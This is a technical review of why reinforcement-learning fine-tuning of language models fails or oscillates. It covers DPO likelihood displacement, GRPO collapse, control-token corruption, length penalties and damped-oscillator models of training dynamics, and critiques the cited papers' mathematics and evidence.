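A model scores each possible next token by multiplying a list of numbers for the context with a list of numbers for the token. Suppose both lists contain a single number, and the tokens' numbers measure how negative they are: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context's number in the direction of 2 − 3 = −1. A move of one unit changes the three scores by −3, −2 and +2:

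| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 0.5% |
| No | 90% | 25% |
| Yes | 5% | 75% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 18 to 49, so the training loss has fallen, but the model now usually outputs the opposite of the preferred answer in the data.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained with DPO on a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, the probability of the preferred answer "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred answers.

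The same effect can end a GRPO run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen2.5 models trained to answer questions using a search tool. Many wrong answers began with a good search query. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong answers retrieved the same documents as a query in a correct answer.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If one of four answers is right and all four open with the same correct query, the query receives an advantage of +1.73 once and −0.58 three times. These cancel, so the query is not reinforced. Deng and colleagues prove that the query's probability can fall when the wrong answers are improbable, which makes their gradients large, and when their internal representations resemble those of right answers.

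In the main example, the probability of correct answers stagnated and then declined slowly from step 60 to step 120, while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability fell sharply and the gradients surged. As answers became less probable, wrong answers produced larger gradients, which reduced the probability further. In all four models tested, ordinary GRPO broke down within 300 steps and the reward fell to zero.

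The fix adds a penalty whenever an update makes a search or answer with non-negative advantage less likely overall. The Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct run failed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but with a weight of 0.2 it was still stable at step 500. The average score on seven question-answering tests was 44.1% with the penalty, compared with 33.6% for the best checkpoint before failure without it.

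Deng and colleagues regard displacement as the primary cause and note that engine mismatch does not explain PPO's greater stability on the search task. Their fix does not show which explanation is right, because penalizing falling probabilities would slow the damage from many causes. Running the same task on an engine like VeXact would distinguish between the two explanations. GSPO also broke down on this task, so its stability in the mixture-of-experts experiments does not extend to every kind of training.

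### Control tokens in ordinary text

A model that uses tools writes special control tokens to mark where a tool call begins and where a message ends. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark that requires a model to complete several tool calls over a conversation. The model received a positive reward only if it completed the whole sequence.

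Early in training, tool calls and ordinary replies had separate, valid formats. Fragments of control tokens then began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually, most outputs were little more than the marker that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the message. The reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence spiked and stayed high.

An all-or-nothing reward can make a gradual decline look sudden. Suppose a task needs ten tool calls, and each independently has a 99% chance of being correctly formatted. All ten will be correct about 90% of the time. If the chance per call drops to 90%, all ten will be correct about 35% of the time, and if it drops to 80%, about 11%.

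Hao and colleagues argue that the model keeps its ability to use tools but that the corrupted format hides it. They note that its performance held up relatively well when they changed the tool-call format at test time. Training on correct examples before reinforcement learning prevented the failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In Qwen3-1.7B it raised performance considerably, but some runs still broke down later. Alternating between the two kinds of training improved stability but worsened results on unfamiliar formats and content. These results show that examples can protect the format, but they do not explain why reinforcement learning favoured the control tokens.

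### Length penalties

Rewarding brevity along with correctness can also contribute to a failure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps on mathematics problems. Correct answers earned a bonus for being short, and in some runs a second term, with weight b, made the reward for wrong answers depend on length too. The base model solved 88.8% of the MATH-500 problems, using 5,553 tokens on average.

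| Weight b on wrong answers | Onset of failure | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first seed | none | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | step 600 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | step 600 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | step 800 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | step 1,000 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with the second term failed, and Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause. But one of the two runs without that term failed just as early and ended with the lowest accuracy of any run.

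Their formula also conflicts with their explanation, which depends on a penalty that grows with length. A wrong answer of length ℓ receives −b(1 − ℓ/L), where L is the maximum length, so the penalty is largest for short answers and encourages longer wrong ones. If they ran the printed formula, the second term should have slowed the shortening. In the table, a larger b does go with a later failure and longer answers, but with one run per weight, this order could be due to chance.

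The explanation also has a mathematical problem. Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits any advantage to √(G − 1) for a group of G answers, or 3.9 for the groups of 16 used here. Advantages therefore cannot grow without limit, as claimed, when all answers in a group are wrong and almost equally long. In the paper's example with two answers, each advantage is always +1 or −1.

Standardisation could help explain why tiny weights matter. When all answers in a group are wrong, multiplying b by ten leaves every advantage unchanged, because the factor cancels. The same is true of the brevity bonus when all answers are correct. At almost 90% accuracy, all-correct groups are probably much more common than all-wrong ones, and all five runs had the bonus. The bonus is therefore at least as plausible a cause as the second term.

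Penalties on wrong answers may still be harmful. The study also tested a reward that penalizes length whether the answer is right or wrong, and reports failures for all continuous penalties on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues' fix gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers, measures length against a running average of recent correct ones, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It cut token use on MATH-500 by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the base model's.

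### One learning-rate spike

A perturbation test deliberately disturbs a healthy run and records whether it recovers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, briefly raised the learning rate while training the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. PPO's performance collapsed and did not recover. SAC and TD3 had reached comparable rewards before the spike and remained stable after it.

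One plausible reason is that PPO learns from what the current policy has just done, so when the policy gets worse, its training data does too. SAC and TD3 also learn from stored past experience, which still contains good behaviour after the policy gets worse. Pooled comparisons protect a reward model in a similar way.

GRPO shares PPO's clipped update and its dependence on recent samples, so a language model trained with GRPO could be vulnerable to the same kind of spike, but the robot experiment does not establish this. A language model starts with extensive abilities from pretraining, and a KL penalty may keep it close to that starting point. Some of the study's evidence about language models comes from reports of loss spikes during the pretraining of GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, which involved no preferences or rewards.

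The test also doesn't measure local stability, since a large enough spike can derail even a locally stable run. Zhang and colleagues showed that a single spike ruined PPO's training, but this does little to explain why undisturbed runs fail.

### Instability, drift or software fault

Local stability is a property of fixed points. Most of these runs had not reached one, since they were still improving shortly before they failed. The closest equivalent of local instability is a change that accelerates itself, as in the search experiment after step 120. The growing mismatch in mixture-of-experts models may be another case. Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the mismatch biases the objective and the bias increases the mismatch. But they do not estimate a growth factor, and the rise in σ from 0.0142 to 0.0266 could also be steady drift without feedback.

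The length experiment looks more like slow drift past a threshold. In the failed run without the second term, answers shortened from 4,753 tokens at step 200 to 2,778 at step 400, while accuracy stayed at 87.8%. By step 600, answers were down to 1,634 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 80.6%. The model changed steadily, but accuracy fell only once the answers became too short to solve the problems. The spread of control tokens through ordinary text also fits this description.

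Engine mismatch begins as a software fault, meaning that the software does not carry out the intended algorithm. VeXact confirms this, since removing the fault also removes the failure. Although the fault was present from the first step, the large model improved for 280 steps, so the damage must have accumulated or grown during training. A software fault can therefore start a drift or an accelerating feedback loop.

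Lowering the learning rate helps distinguish overshoot from drift. Overshoot disappears below some critical rate, whereas halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps that drift takes to reach the same threshold. Asghari and colleagues found that a lower rate delayed the drop, which points to drift.

A decaying learning rate is harder to interpret because it could either prevent overshoot or stop a drift before it reaches the threshold. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that repeatedly halving the rate kept engine mismatch at a safe level. This could have stopped a drift because, until the schedule reaches its minimum, halving the rate every n steps limits the total movement to at most that of 2n steps at the original rate.

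Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with different data is another useful test. If the new run succeeds, an unlucky batch may have caused the failure. Dong and colleagues report that neither earlier checkpoints nor new batches prevented collapse, and they attribute this to the feedback loop. But restarting from a checkpoint saved before the mismatch grew would reset that loop, so a second failure would suggest that the training setup itself drives the model towards collapse.

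### What the training curves can distinguish

A falling reward is often a late sign of failure, and it does not identify the cause. In the search experiment, the probability of correct answers declined for about 60 steps before the reward began to fall. The trainer already computes these probabilities, so tracking them adds little computation.

The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of an update, distinguishes explosive failures from quiet ones. It surged in the search experiment and in the REINFORCE runs with vLLM. In the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, it spiked only after the reward had begun to fall. When GRPO used recorded probabilities, the reward declined without a comparable disturbance in the loss, so a run can fail even when its loss curve looks steady.

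KL curves depend on which two distributions they compare. With recomputed probabilities, both distributions came from the training engine, and the measured divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. With recorded probabilities, one came from the inference engine, and the divergence rose. Some estimates also average positive and negative values, which can cancel. If one token's log-probability rises by 0.5 and another's falls by 0.5, the simplest estimate is zero although both have changed. A trainer can detect engine mismatch more directly by monitoring σ.

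When training failed, entropy rose sharply in the search experiment, as the model became unsure of its next token, but fell in Dong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts run. A sharp rise together with surging gradients suggests that the output is losing coherence. A fall is ambiguous because it also accompanies ordinary learning and gradual loss of diversity.

Combining several signals might give earlier warnings. Zhang and colleagues compressed many training statistics into a few numbers and found unusual values before each collapse. They identified these values by looking back from a known point of failure, so the result does not measure how often the same signal would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. In the tool-use and length experiments, the problem was directly visible in simpler measurements, namely the share of replies with misplaced control tokens and the average answer length.

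## A damped-oscillator model of GRPO training

Two papers on GRPO use equations to try to predict where a run will settle and when it will oscillate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) follows the success rate from one round to the next. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result and describes the average reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring, with time measured in optimiser steps.

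### The success rate from round to round

Suppose a checker gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and a policy solves a problem with probability p. The reward then has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. At p = 20%, these are +2 and −0.5. The gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 50% and grows as p approaches 0% or 100%.

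Mroueh leaves out GRPO's limits on the size of each update and assumes that every round reaches the best policy under a KL penalty with weight w and a fixed reference. All right answers share one advantage and all wrong answers share another, so a round only changes the odds between the two groups:

log-odds of p(n+1) = log-odds of p(ref) + 1/(w √(p(n)(1 − p(n))))

Each round depends on the previous one only through the success rate. The table shows three calculated runs of this recursion, each starting from the reference policy.

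| KL weight w | Success rate in rounds 0 to 5 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 75, 72, 70, 69, 68 |
| 0.5 | 20, 97, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 5 | 0.1, 35, 0.15, 14, 0.18, 10 |

The last term of the recursion is always positive, so every fixed point p* lies above the reference policy's success rate. Mroueh calls this success amplification. Close to a fixed point, the growth factor is

(2p* − 1) / (2w √(p*(1 − p*)))

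The success rate converges locally if the size of this factor is below 1, which requires the KL weight w to exceed |2p* − 1| / (2√(p*(1 − p*))). Because p* depends on w, this threshold also changes with w.

In the first row of the table, the growth factor is 0.39 and the success rate settles at 68% after overshooting once. Halving the KL weight removes that fixed point and sends the success rate to nearly 100%. In the third case, which Mroueh describes as divergent, the calculated fixed point is 0.86% with a growth factor of −1.06, and the success rate ends up alternating between about 0.2% and 5.9%. When correct answers are rare, each one has a very large advantage, so the success rate jumps. The advantage then shrinks, and the KL penalty pulls the policy most of the way back.

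Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a KL weight of 0.1. The average success rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate on some problems climbed quickly to 100%, while on others it oscillated, which Mroueh compares to the third case in the table.

The recursion cannot explain those oscillations. With w = 0.1, each round's log-odds are at least 20 above the reference policy's. Alternation requires a fixed point below 50%, which is possible only if the reference policy solves the problem less than about twice in a billion attempts. For any problem that it solves once in 50 attempts, the success rate should approach 100% after one round. The trainer took only ten gradient steps per batch, so it probably stopped far short of the optimum. Each success rate also came from 50 samples, which gives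 a standard error of 7 percentage points near 50%, and updates on other problems could have changed the rate too.

The paper also reports that success rates moved closer to their predicted fixed points during training. For problems with any measured success, almost all of those fixed points are near 100%, so this shows little more than that the model improved.

### Adding momentum and lag

In a damped oscillator, stiffness pulls a displaced weight back towards its resting point, mass keeps it moving, and damping slows it down. The damping ratio ζ combines these three properties. If ζ is below 1, the weight overshoots and oscillates around the resting point, while if ζ is above 1, the system is overdamped and the weight returns slowly. Critical damping, at ζ = 1, gives the fastest return without overshoot.

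Ghosh and colleagues reduce the whole policy to its expected reward. Let e be the distance of that reward from its fixed point. Plain gradient steps with learning rate η shrink e by a fraction ηk per step, where k is the stiffness. Two features of real training change this rule:

- Momentum repeats a fraction μ of the previous step, so the policy keeps moving in its old direction.
- The answers come from a policy that is L steps old, and the model assumes that the restoring pull depends on e as it was at that time.

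Near the fixed point, the rule becomes

e(t+1) − e(t) = μ [e(t) − e(t−1)] − ηk e(t−L)

To turn this into an oscillator, Ghosh and colleagues treat e as a smooth function of time. They replace e(t±1) with e ± e′ + e″/2, where e′ is the speed of change and e″ the acceleration, and replace e(t−L) with e − L e′ + L² e″/2. Collecting terms gives

mass × e″ + damping × e′ + k e = noise

with

mass = [(1 + μ) + kηL²] / (2η)

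damping = [(1 − μ) − kηL] / η

ζ = [(1 − μ) − kηL] / √(2kη[(1 + μ) + kηL²])

Momentum increases the mass and reduces the damping. Lag does the same, because the policy is still responding to an old error after the error has shrunk. The damping turns negative, and the linear model becomes unstable, when

kηL > 1 − μ

The group size G, the number of answers sampled per prompt, affects only the noise. Averaging over G answers makes the noise variance proportional to 1/G, so increasing G from 4 to 16 should halve the typical fluctuation around the fixed point and leave the average path unchanged.

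Reducing the policy to a single number, its expected reward, is the model's weakest step. The reduction is exact only in special cases, although Ghosh and colleagues call it exact for a policy stored as a table of probabilities. Two policies with the same expected reward can learn differently. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle answer and one that splits evenly between the other two both have an expected reward of 1. The first cannot improve by sampling, because it never samples a better answer, while the second improves quickly. A single number also can't represent a cycle among three answers, which can occur without any inertia.

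The model takes its fixed point and growth factor from Mroueh, whose recursion describes a full round that ends at the optimum. Ghosh and colleagues apply that growth factor to a single optimiser step, which matches Mroueh's recursion only if one step completes a round.

### Three language models on GSM8K

Ghosh and colleagues trained Nemotron-Mini-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K for two epochs. They updated only a small set of added weights, using a learning rate of 0.00001 and a KL weight of 0.005. They trained each model with groups of 4 and 16 answers and with two random seeds.

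They then fitted every seed-averaged curve with the critically damped solution

R(t) = R(end) − [R(end) − R(0)] (1 + ωt) exp(−ωt)

The starting reward, the final reward and the rate ω were free parameters. The table shows R², the share of a curve's variation that the fit reproduces.

| Curve | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | at least 0.91 | at least 0.91 |
| Reward on held-out problems | about 0.55 to 0.69 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
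| Accuracy on held-out problems | about 0.55 to 0.69 for two models, 0.97 for the Qwen model | 0.75 to 0.95 |

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weaker fits at group size 4 to sparse measurements, since they evaluated the models only every 100 steps and these runs had fewer steps. This is plausible, but the held-out evidence is still uneven. The training fits show that a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers can follow a reward that rises and then levels off. They do not test the formulas for mass and damping, because nobody measured k independently in these runs and the list of training settings omits the momentum and the refresh interval.

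No run came near the oscillatory regime, and gradient norms stayed bounded. Ghosh and colleagues say the small learning rate kept every run deep in the overdamped range. The predictions that distinguish an oscillator from simple saturation have therefore not been tested on language models.

The results for different group sizes are also mixed. The final training reward and the shape of the curve were similar for both sizes, as predicted, and the larger groups showed less scatter between seeds. But on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the training problems, the DeepSeek-7B model solved 40.3% after training with groups of 4 and 30.8% with groups of 16, compared with 25.6% before training. With only two seeds, this difference could be due to chance, but it is far larger than the reported spread between seeds.

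The amount of data per update may have differed from what the noise formula assumes. The batch size was 4, accumulated over 4 passes. If the batch counts answers, as it did in Mroueh's experiment, each update on a single processor used 16 answers, drawn from four prompts at group size 4 and from one prompt at group size 16. That would explain why the runs with larger groups had more steps. Each update would also have used the same number of answers at both group sizes, so the comparison would not isolate the 1/G effect.

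One of the paper's checks on the noise appears to test the wrong prediction. Ghosh and colleagues divide the within-group reward variance by the group size G, plot the result for G = 4 and G = 16, and expect the two curves to coincide. If the variance does not depend on group size, as the model assumes, the curves should differ by a factor of four. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the gap they found as a departure from the theory, but a factor-of-four gap would be consistent with it.

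Group size does affect how often GRPO gets no learning signal from a group, which happens when all the answers receive the same reward. At a success rate of 90%, this occurs in 66% of groups of 4 but only 19% of groups of 16, so smaller groups should lose more of their learning signal as the model improves. Ghosh and colleagues observed such groups becoming more common during training, especially with DeepSeek-7B. They treat this as a sign that the policy is concentrating on fewer answers, but a rising success rate alone would make these groups more common.

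The reward's plateau is also probably not Mroueh's fixed point, p*. At a KL weight of 0.005, the recursion adds at least 400 to the reference policy's log-odds, which puts p* at almost 100% for any problem the model can solve at all. But after training, Nemotron solved only about 20% of the GSM-Plus problems on the first attempt. The plateau more likely comes from problems without a useful learning signal, limited generalisation or slow progress than from a balance between reward and KL penalty.

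### Oscillation in an eight-answer policy

To reach the oscillatory regime, Ghosh and colleagues simulated a policy for a single prompt with eight possible answers, each with a fixed reward. They used uniform reference and starting policies, a KL weight of 1, and exact averages instead of sampling, which eliminated sampling noise. In a separate run without momentum, they measured a stiffness of k = 0.12 and a fixed point at an expected reward of 1.35.

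With η = 0.30 and μ = 0.80, they increased the lag step by step. At small lags, they report that the policy approached the fixed point monotonically. Larger lags produced a single overshoot and then decaying swings. Beyond the predicted threshold, the policy kept oscillating, but the swings stayed bounded because an average of eight rewards must lie between the lowest and the highest.

They also varied the learning rate and the lag together. When the learning rate was small and the lag was large, the boundary between monotone and oscillating runs lay close to the line kηL = 1 − μ. They drew this line using the separately measured k, without adjusting it to fit, and consider the match their central positive result.

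The paper's formulas give the following values for the sweep over lags, by calculation:

| Lag L | Damping ratio | Predicted first overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 87% |
| 6 | negative | swings grow |

The threshold is 0.20/(0.12 × 0.30), or about 5.6 steps. But the damping ratio is below 1 even without lag. The formulas therefore predict that momentum alone makes the reward overshoot by 12% of the initial distance, which contradicts the reported monotone runs.

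Ghosh and colleagues say that their expansion places the start of oscillation too early because it drops higher-order terms. That cannot explain the overshoot without lag. The original step-by-step rule needs no expansion in that case, and its growth factors are the roots of

z² − (1 + μ − ηk) z + μ = 0

For the values above, the characteristic roots are 0.88 ± 0.15i, with magnitude 0.89, and the model overshoots by 12% when it starts from rest. A monotone return would require ηk to be at most (1 − √μ)², or 0.011. This means a stiffness k below 0.037, which is less than a third of the measured value. Lowering k that far would raise the predicted threshold from 5.6 steps to at least 18, so a single value of k cannot account for both the monotone runs and the threshold.

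The way k was measured may explain the discrepancy. The formulas describe small departures from the fixed point, but Ghosh and colleagues estimated k from the speed of early training, when the policy was still far from it. If the pull toward the fixed point weakens as the policy gets closer, this estimate of k is too high near the fixed point. The eight-answer policy could then return smoothly even though a linear model with k = 0.12 would overshoot.

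The threshold itself is only approximate. For the same settings, the step-by-step rule with its full delay becomes unstable at a lag of about 6.5 rather than 5.6. The difference is larger when the learning rate is small and the lag long, exactly where Ghosh and colleagues expect their formula to be most accurate. Momentum then acts almost instantly compared with the lag, and the rule reduces to a standard delay equation with known limits:

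| kηL / (1 − μ) | Behaviour of the delay equation |
|---|---|
| below 0.37 | monotone return |
| 1 | first overshoot of 50%, then each swing about half the last |
| above 1.57 | growing swings |

The paper's threshold corresponds to the middle row, so it marks neither the start of oscillation nor the loss of stability. If the full pull were delayed and k were right, the simulation should have begun to overshoot at little more than a third of the predicted threshold, but it stayed monotone almost up to that threshold. Unless the classification ignored large overshoots, the policy was more stable than the assumed delay allows.

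### Whether old answers delay the pull

GRPO's importance weights are one explanation for this extra stability. Each weight is an answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it.

Averaged over many samples, the older policy's probability cancels. An answer appears in proportion to its old probability, and the weight divides by that probability and multiplies by the current one. Subtracting the old mean reward makes no difference to the average either, because it shifts all answers equally. What remains is

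average update = (gradient of the current expected reward) / (old standard deviation) − w × (gradient of the current KL divergence)

Only the standard deviation in this formula is old, and it sets the scale of the reward term. Both gradients use the current policy, whereas the oscillator model assumes that the entire pull is L steps old.

The effect of the remaining delay is easy to calculate for right and wrong answers with a single log-odds. Let x be its departure from the fixed point and h the growth factor in Mroueh's recursion. Near the fixed point, the update is proportional to

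−[x(t) − h x(t−L)]

In the example that settles at 68%, h is 0.39. The delayed part is smaller than the current part and pushes away from equilibrium, so it slows the return without causing an overshoot. In general, if |h| is below 1, no lag can make this loop unstable when the steps are small and there is no momentum.

If the trainer waits a very long time before refreshing the sampling policy, the current policy settles completely between refreshes, and each refresh multiplies the departure by h, as in Mroueh's recursion. In this simple case, a longer refresh interval moves training towards full rounds, and training is stable exactly when |h| < 1, whatever the value of kηL.

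The cancellation is incomplete in practice because GRPO usually weights each token separately and limits each token's change, and because small batches make the weights noisy. Lag can therefore still do harm, but not necessarily by acting like a delayed spring.

The model also uses a longer lag than its description of training implies. If the trainer refreshes the sampling policy every six steps, the answers are between zero and five steps old, or 2.5 on average. In the equations, they are always six steps old.

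Using older answers does not appear to make GRPO unstable in general. Mroueh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared GRPO on fresh answers with a version that uses answers from an earlier policy. The second version performed as well or significantly better. There could still be a stability threshold at longer lags or higher learning rates, since the damped-oscillator model allows good performance below the threshold.

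Ghosh and colleagues interpret the importance weights in their GSM8K runs, where the largest in a batch stayed between about 2.3 and 2.9, as evidence that the sampling policy lagged behind the policy being trained. But the names of their logged measurements match those in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training program. By default, that program makes only one update per batch of answers, so there is no lag, and it uses importance weights to correct for the mismatch between inference and training engines. If Ghosh and colleagues used those defaults, the weights measured this mismatch instead of lag.

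### Momentum and the slow start

The model's explanation of the slow start in reward curves is easier to check against the training runs. A single exponential rises fastest at the first step, whereas an oscillator that starts from rest gathers speed gradually, so its reward follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then rapidly, then levels off. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the slow start in their GSM8K runs as inertia from momentum and lag.

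The duration of momentum doesn't fit the curve. At μ = 0.9, a common setting, a step still has 35% of its influence ten steps later, so momentum acts over roughly ten steps. Without lag, critical damping at this value requires ω = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ) = 1/19. The curve would then be steepest at step 19 and would cover 95% of the distance to the plateau by step 90. Moving the steepest point to step 100 would require a lag of about 120 steps in the oscillator formulas.

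Overdamped runs are slower, and inertia affects the shape of their reward curves even less. If the reward takes about 500 steps to cover 63% of the distance to its plateau, with μ = 0.9 and no lag, the curve is steepest around step 39, when the reward has covered only 6% of the distance. After that, the curve is almost the same as a single exponential shifted by ten steps. The effect of inertia would be nearly invisible on a plot of thousands of steps.

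It is therefore puzzling that Ghosh and colleagues fit all their runs with the critically damped curve. They say the runs are deep in the overdamped regime, where the model predicts a nearly exponential curve. The critically damped curve is always steepest 26% of the way to the plateau, which gives it a conspicuous slow start. A good fit shows that the data have this shape, but not that the damping ratio was 1 or that momentum caused the slow start. A fit with ζ as a free parameter, or with ω calculated from known settings, would have tested the model.

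Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would also change the formulas. Ghosh and colleagues equate μ with the coefficient that Adam uses to average recent gradients. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − μ before adding it to the average, whereas the oscillator model adds it in full. Replacing η with (1 − μ)η to account for this turns the instability condition into kηL > 1, which no longer depends on μ. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so, unlike a spring's pull, its steps do not shrink in proportion to the distance from the fixed point.

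### Other explanations of an S-shaped curve

S-shaped reward curves in GRPO were known before the oscillator model. In *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama and two Qwen models, each with three to eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In all four, the reward barely changed during the first 10% of training, rose steeply over the next 10%, and then levelled off. In a 1,000-step run, the slow start would last 100 steps, about ten times as long as the momentum effect at μ = 0.9.

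Nimmaturi and colleagues describe these curves with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that involves no inertia. Their formula adds the starting reward, 2.5 points per billion parameters, and a logistic term that never exceeds 0.401. It therefore predicts that an eight-billion-parameter model leads a three-billion-parameter one by 12.5 points before training begins, and that training adds less than half a point. The observed plateaus of the two Llama models, 20.8 and 8.7, differ by 12.1 points, which is close to the predicted lead. The formula's accuracy thus depends mostly on model size and is little evidence that it describes the course of training.

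The same paper proposes a power law in which the remaining distance to the maximum reward falls as the number of steps to the power −0.3. Under this law, the reward would cover half the distance by step 10 with no slow start, which conflicts with the logistic curve.

Ghosh and colleagues start from another curve, a single exponential whose timescale grows with model size to the power 0.3, which they credit to Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*. The timescale should therefore be 34% longer for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a three-billion-parameter one. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as lower stiffness in larger models, but they take the exponent from the earlier fit rather than deriving it from their theory. Nimmaturi and colleagues found that all four of their models changed phase at the same fraction of training, which does not support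 such a slowdown.

A logistic curve follows naturally from learning by trial and error. A policy that rarely gives right answers has few of them to reinforce. As they become more common, learning speeds up, and it slows again when few wrong answers remain. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) solves a general version of this process, the replicator equation, in which an answer's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. With fixed rewards of 0 and 1, the log-odds of success rise at a constant speed. Starting from 2%, the success rate after equal intervals is

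2%, 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75%, 89%

GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this effect but does not remove it. With this division, the replicator rule changes the success rate p at a speed of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14 when p is 2% and 0.50 when p is 50%.

Small groups can prolong the slow start. At a success rate of 2%, only 8% of groups of 4 contain a right answer, compared with 28% of groups of 16. The other groups contain only wrong answers and contribute nothing. Learning the answer format could cause a similar delay, since the checker in the GSM8K runs had to extract a final answer before it could give a reward. The common precaution of raising the learning rate gradually at the beginning could also cause a delay.

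Changing one setting at a time would separate momentum from the growth of rare successes:

| Change to the run | Slow start from momentum | Slow start from rare successes |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a success rate above 50% | remains | disappears |
| Remove momentum, keeping the overall speed of learning the same | disappears | remains |
| Halve the learning rate | lasts a few steps longer | lasts twice as long |
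| Reset the momentum halfway through | returns for about ten steps | does not return |

None of these papers reports such a comparison, though a developer who only wants to forecast a run may not need one. Devvrit et al. (2026), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, successfully predicted validation performance on a single run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But a curve that forecasts the plateau cannot show how the run would respond to a longer lag or a higher learning rate. The oscillator model needs the correct mechanism to predict those responses.

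## Where oscillator models apply and where they mislead

A damped-oscillator equation can fit almost any curve that overshoots and then settles, because the fit is free to choose the size, period, phase, speed of decay and resting level. To predict how a run would respond to a new setting, the model needs four things from the training system itself:

- a displacement that someone can measure, such as the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit
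- a restoring force that pushes the displacement back towards zero
- a second state that stores past error, and so keeps pushing after the error has gone
- coefficients that someone has measured separately from the curve they are meant to explain

Without a second state variable, a system displaced once returns smoothly to its resting point, unless its steps are so large that each one overshoots. In gradient descent with momentum, the second state variable is the optimiser's velocity. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) derives the oscillator equation by eliminating the velocity from the update.

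Independently measured coefficients are harder to find. Ghosh and colleagues measured the stiffness separately only for their eight-answer policy and left the test on a deep network to future work.

### A penalty that adapts

Adaptive penalties come closest to meeting all four conditions. In safety-constrained reinforcement learning, a policy has to earn reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The trainer multiplies the cost by a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the multiplier while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average cost is below.

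Let x be the excess cost, and u the multiplier's departure from the value that would hold the cost exactly at its limit. Near that point,

x′ = −d x − u

u′ = g x

Here d is the rate at which the cost settles when the multiplier stays fixed, and g is the strength of the adaptive response. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + d x′ + g x = 0, with damping ratio ζ = d/(2√g)

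The trainer logs the cost and stores the multiplier, and runs with a frozen multiplier would reveal d.

Suppose the trainer has kept the multiplier fixed at too low a value, so the cost is one unit above its limit, and then lets the multiplier adapt. The table shows the excess cost for d = 1.

| g | ζ | Excess cost at times 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1, −0.07, −0.34, 0.17, 0.05, −0.08, 0.02 |
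| 0.25 | 1 | 1, 0.91, 0.74, 0.56, 0.41, 0.29, 0.20 |

With g = 4, the cost drops to 0.44 below the limit before swinging back above it, while with g = 0.25 it returns to the limit without overshooting. But the cost is above the limit for much less time with g = 4, and the total excess is 0.8, compared with 4 for g = 0.25. The multiplier has to rise by the same amount in both cases, and it rises only while the cost exceeds the limit, so a smaller g requires more total excess. This gives developers a reason to accept some ringing.

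Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1987), derived the general form of this equation for neural networks. They showed that strengthening the constraint makes the system oscillate around it, and strengthening it further speeds up the oscillation. In one application, their network had to turn a noisy grid into one with exactly one active cell in every row and column. The plain method oscillated without damping. Adding a penalty on the squared constraint violation damped the oscillation, and penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

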